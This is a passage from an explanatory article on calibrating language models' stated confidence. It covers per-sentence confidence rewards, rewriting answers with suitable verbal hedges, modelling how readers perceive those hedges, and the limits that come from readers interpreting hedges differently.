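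Long answers are also harder to handle, because a reader can't tell from a single confidence score for a page of advice which claim is doubtful. Scoring each sentence, as RLMF does, is a sensible response. Tan and colleagues describe another method that gives each sentence a logarithmic reward based on its stated confidence and on whether a judge finds it factually correct. This can work for the factual claims in a travel guide or a medical explanation, but it works less well for a recommendation or an essay's argument, where experts may disagree about what counts as right. A developer would need to define confidence in those cases, for example as the probability that most experts would agree, and would need expert judgments to test it.

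### From a number to a sentence

Training a model to output "Confidence: 6" doesn't necessarily teach it to write "I think", so Liu and colleagues kept the two tasks separate. After RLMF, they gave the answer to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, along with a selection of hedges suited to each sentence's score and details such as the intended audience. The second model then rewrote the answer. They used this arrangement partly because reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few stock phrases, and partly because it lets developers change the style without repeating the training.

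The rewriting barely changed faithful calibration, which fell from 0.84 to 0.82 for Llama and stayed at 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Human raters also preferred the hedges to those of an earlier method that fine-tuned models on hedged examples, with win rates of 95% to 98% for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. But the raters weren't asked how likely each statement seemed to be true, so their preferences don't show that the hedges conveyed the right amount of doubt.

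Yeh and colleagues modeled the meaning of hedges more directly, using two numbers, α and β, to describe the spread of probabilities that readers perceive in a statement. The average is α/(α + β), and a larger sum α + β means that readers agree more closely. An answer with α = 8 and β = 2 sounds 80% sure on average. If such answers are right only 60% of the time, the method lowers the average to 60% and keeps the sum at 10, which gives α = 6 and β = 4. It then picks hedges with a similar average and spread from a prepared list, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

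On three question-answering datasets and five open models, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. However, language models judged how confident the wording sounded, both for the list of hedges and for the evaluation. If people read "most likely" differently from the models, the method would steer towards the wrong target and the evaluation wouldn't reveal the error.

Even a perfect list couldn't make a phrase mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose an answer is 60% likely to be right, and half its readers take the hedge to mean 70% and half 50%. The hedge is calibrated on average, but no reader has the right number. If readers need at least 65% certainty to act, the first half will rely on the answer and the second half will look it up. In tests by Terranova and colleagues, English speakers gave each phrase a range of about 23 points, so disagreements of this size are realistic.

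Hedges based on a calibrated number therefore convey roughly the right amount of doubt, which may be enough for a casual question. For a decision that depends on whether the probability is 60% or 75%, the number itself is safer. Both methods add the hedges after training, where no reward model can penalize them. If a developer used the rewritten answers for another round of ordinary preference training, the same bias against hedging would apply, and the model could learn to drop the hedges again.
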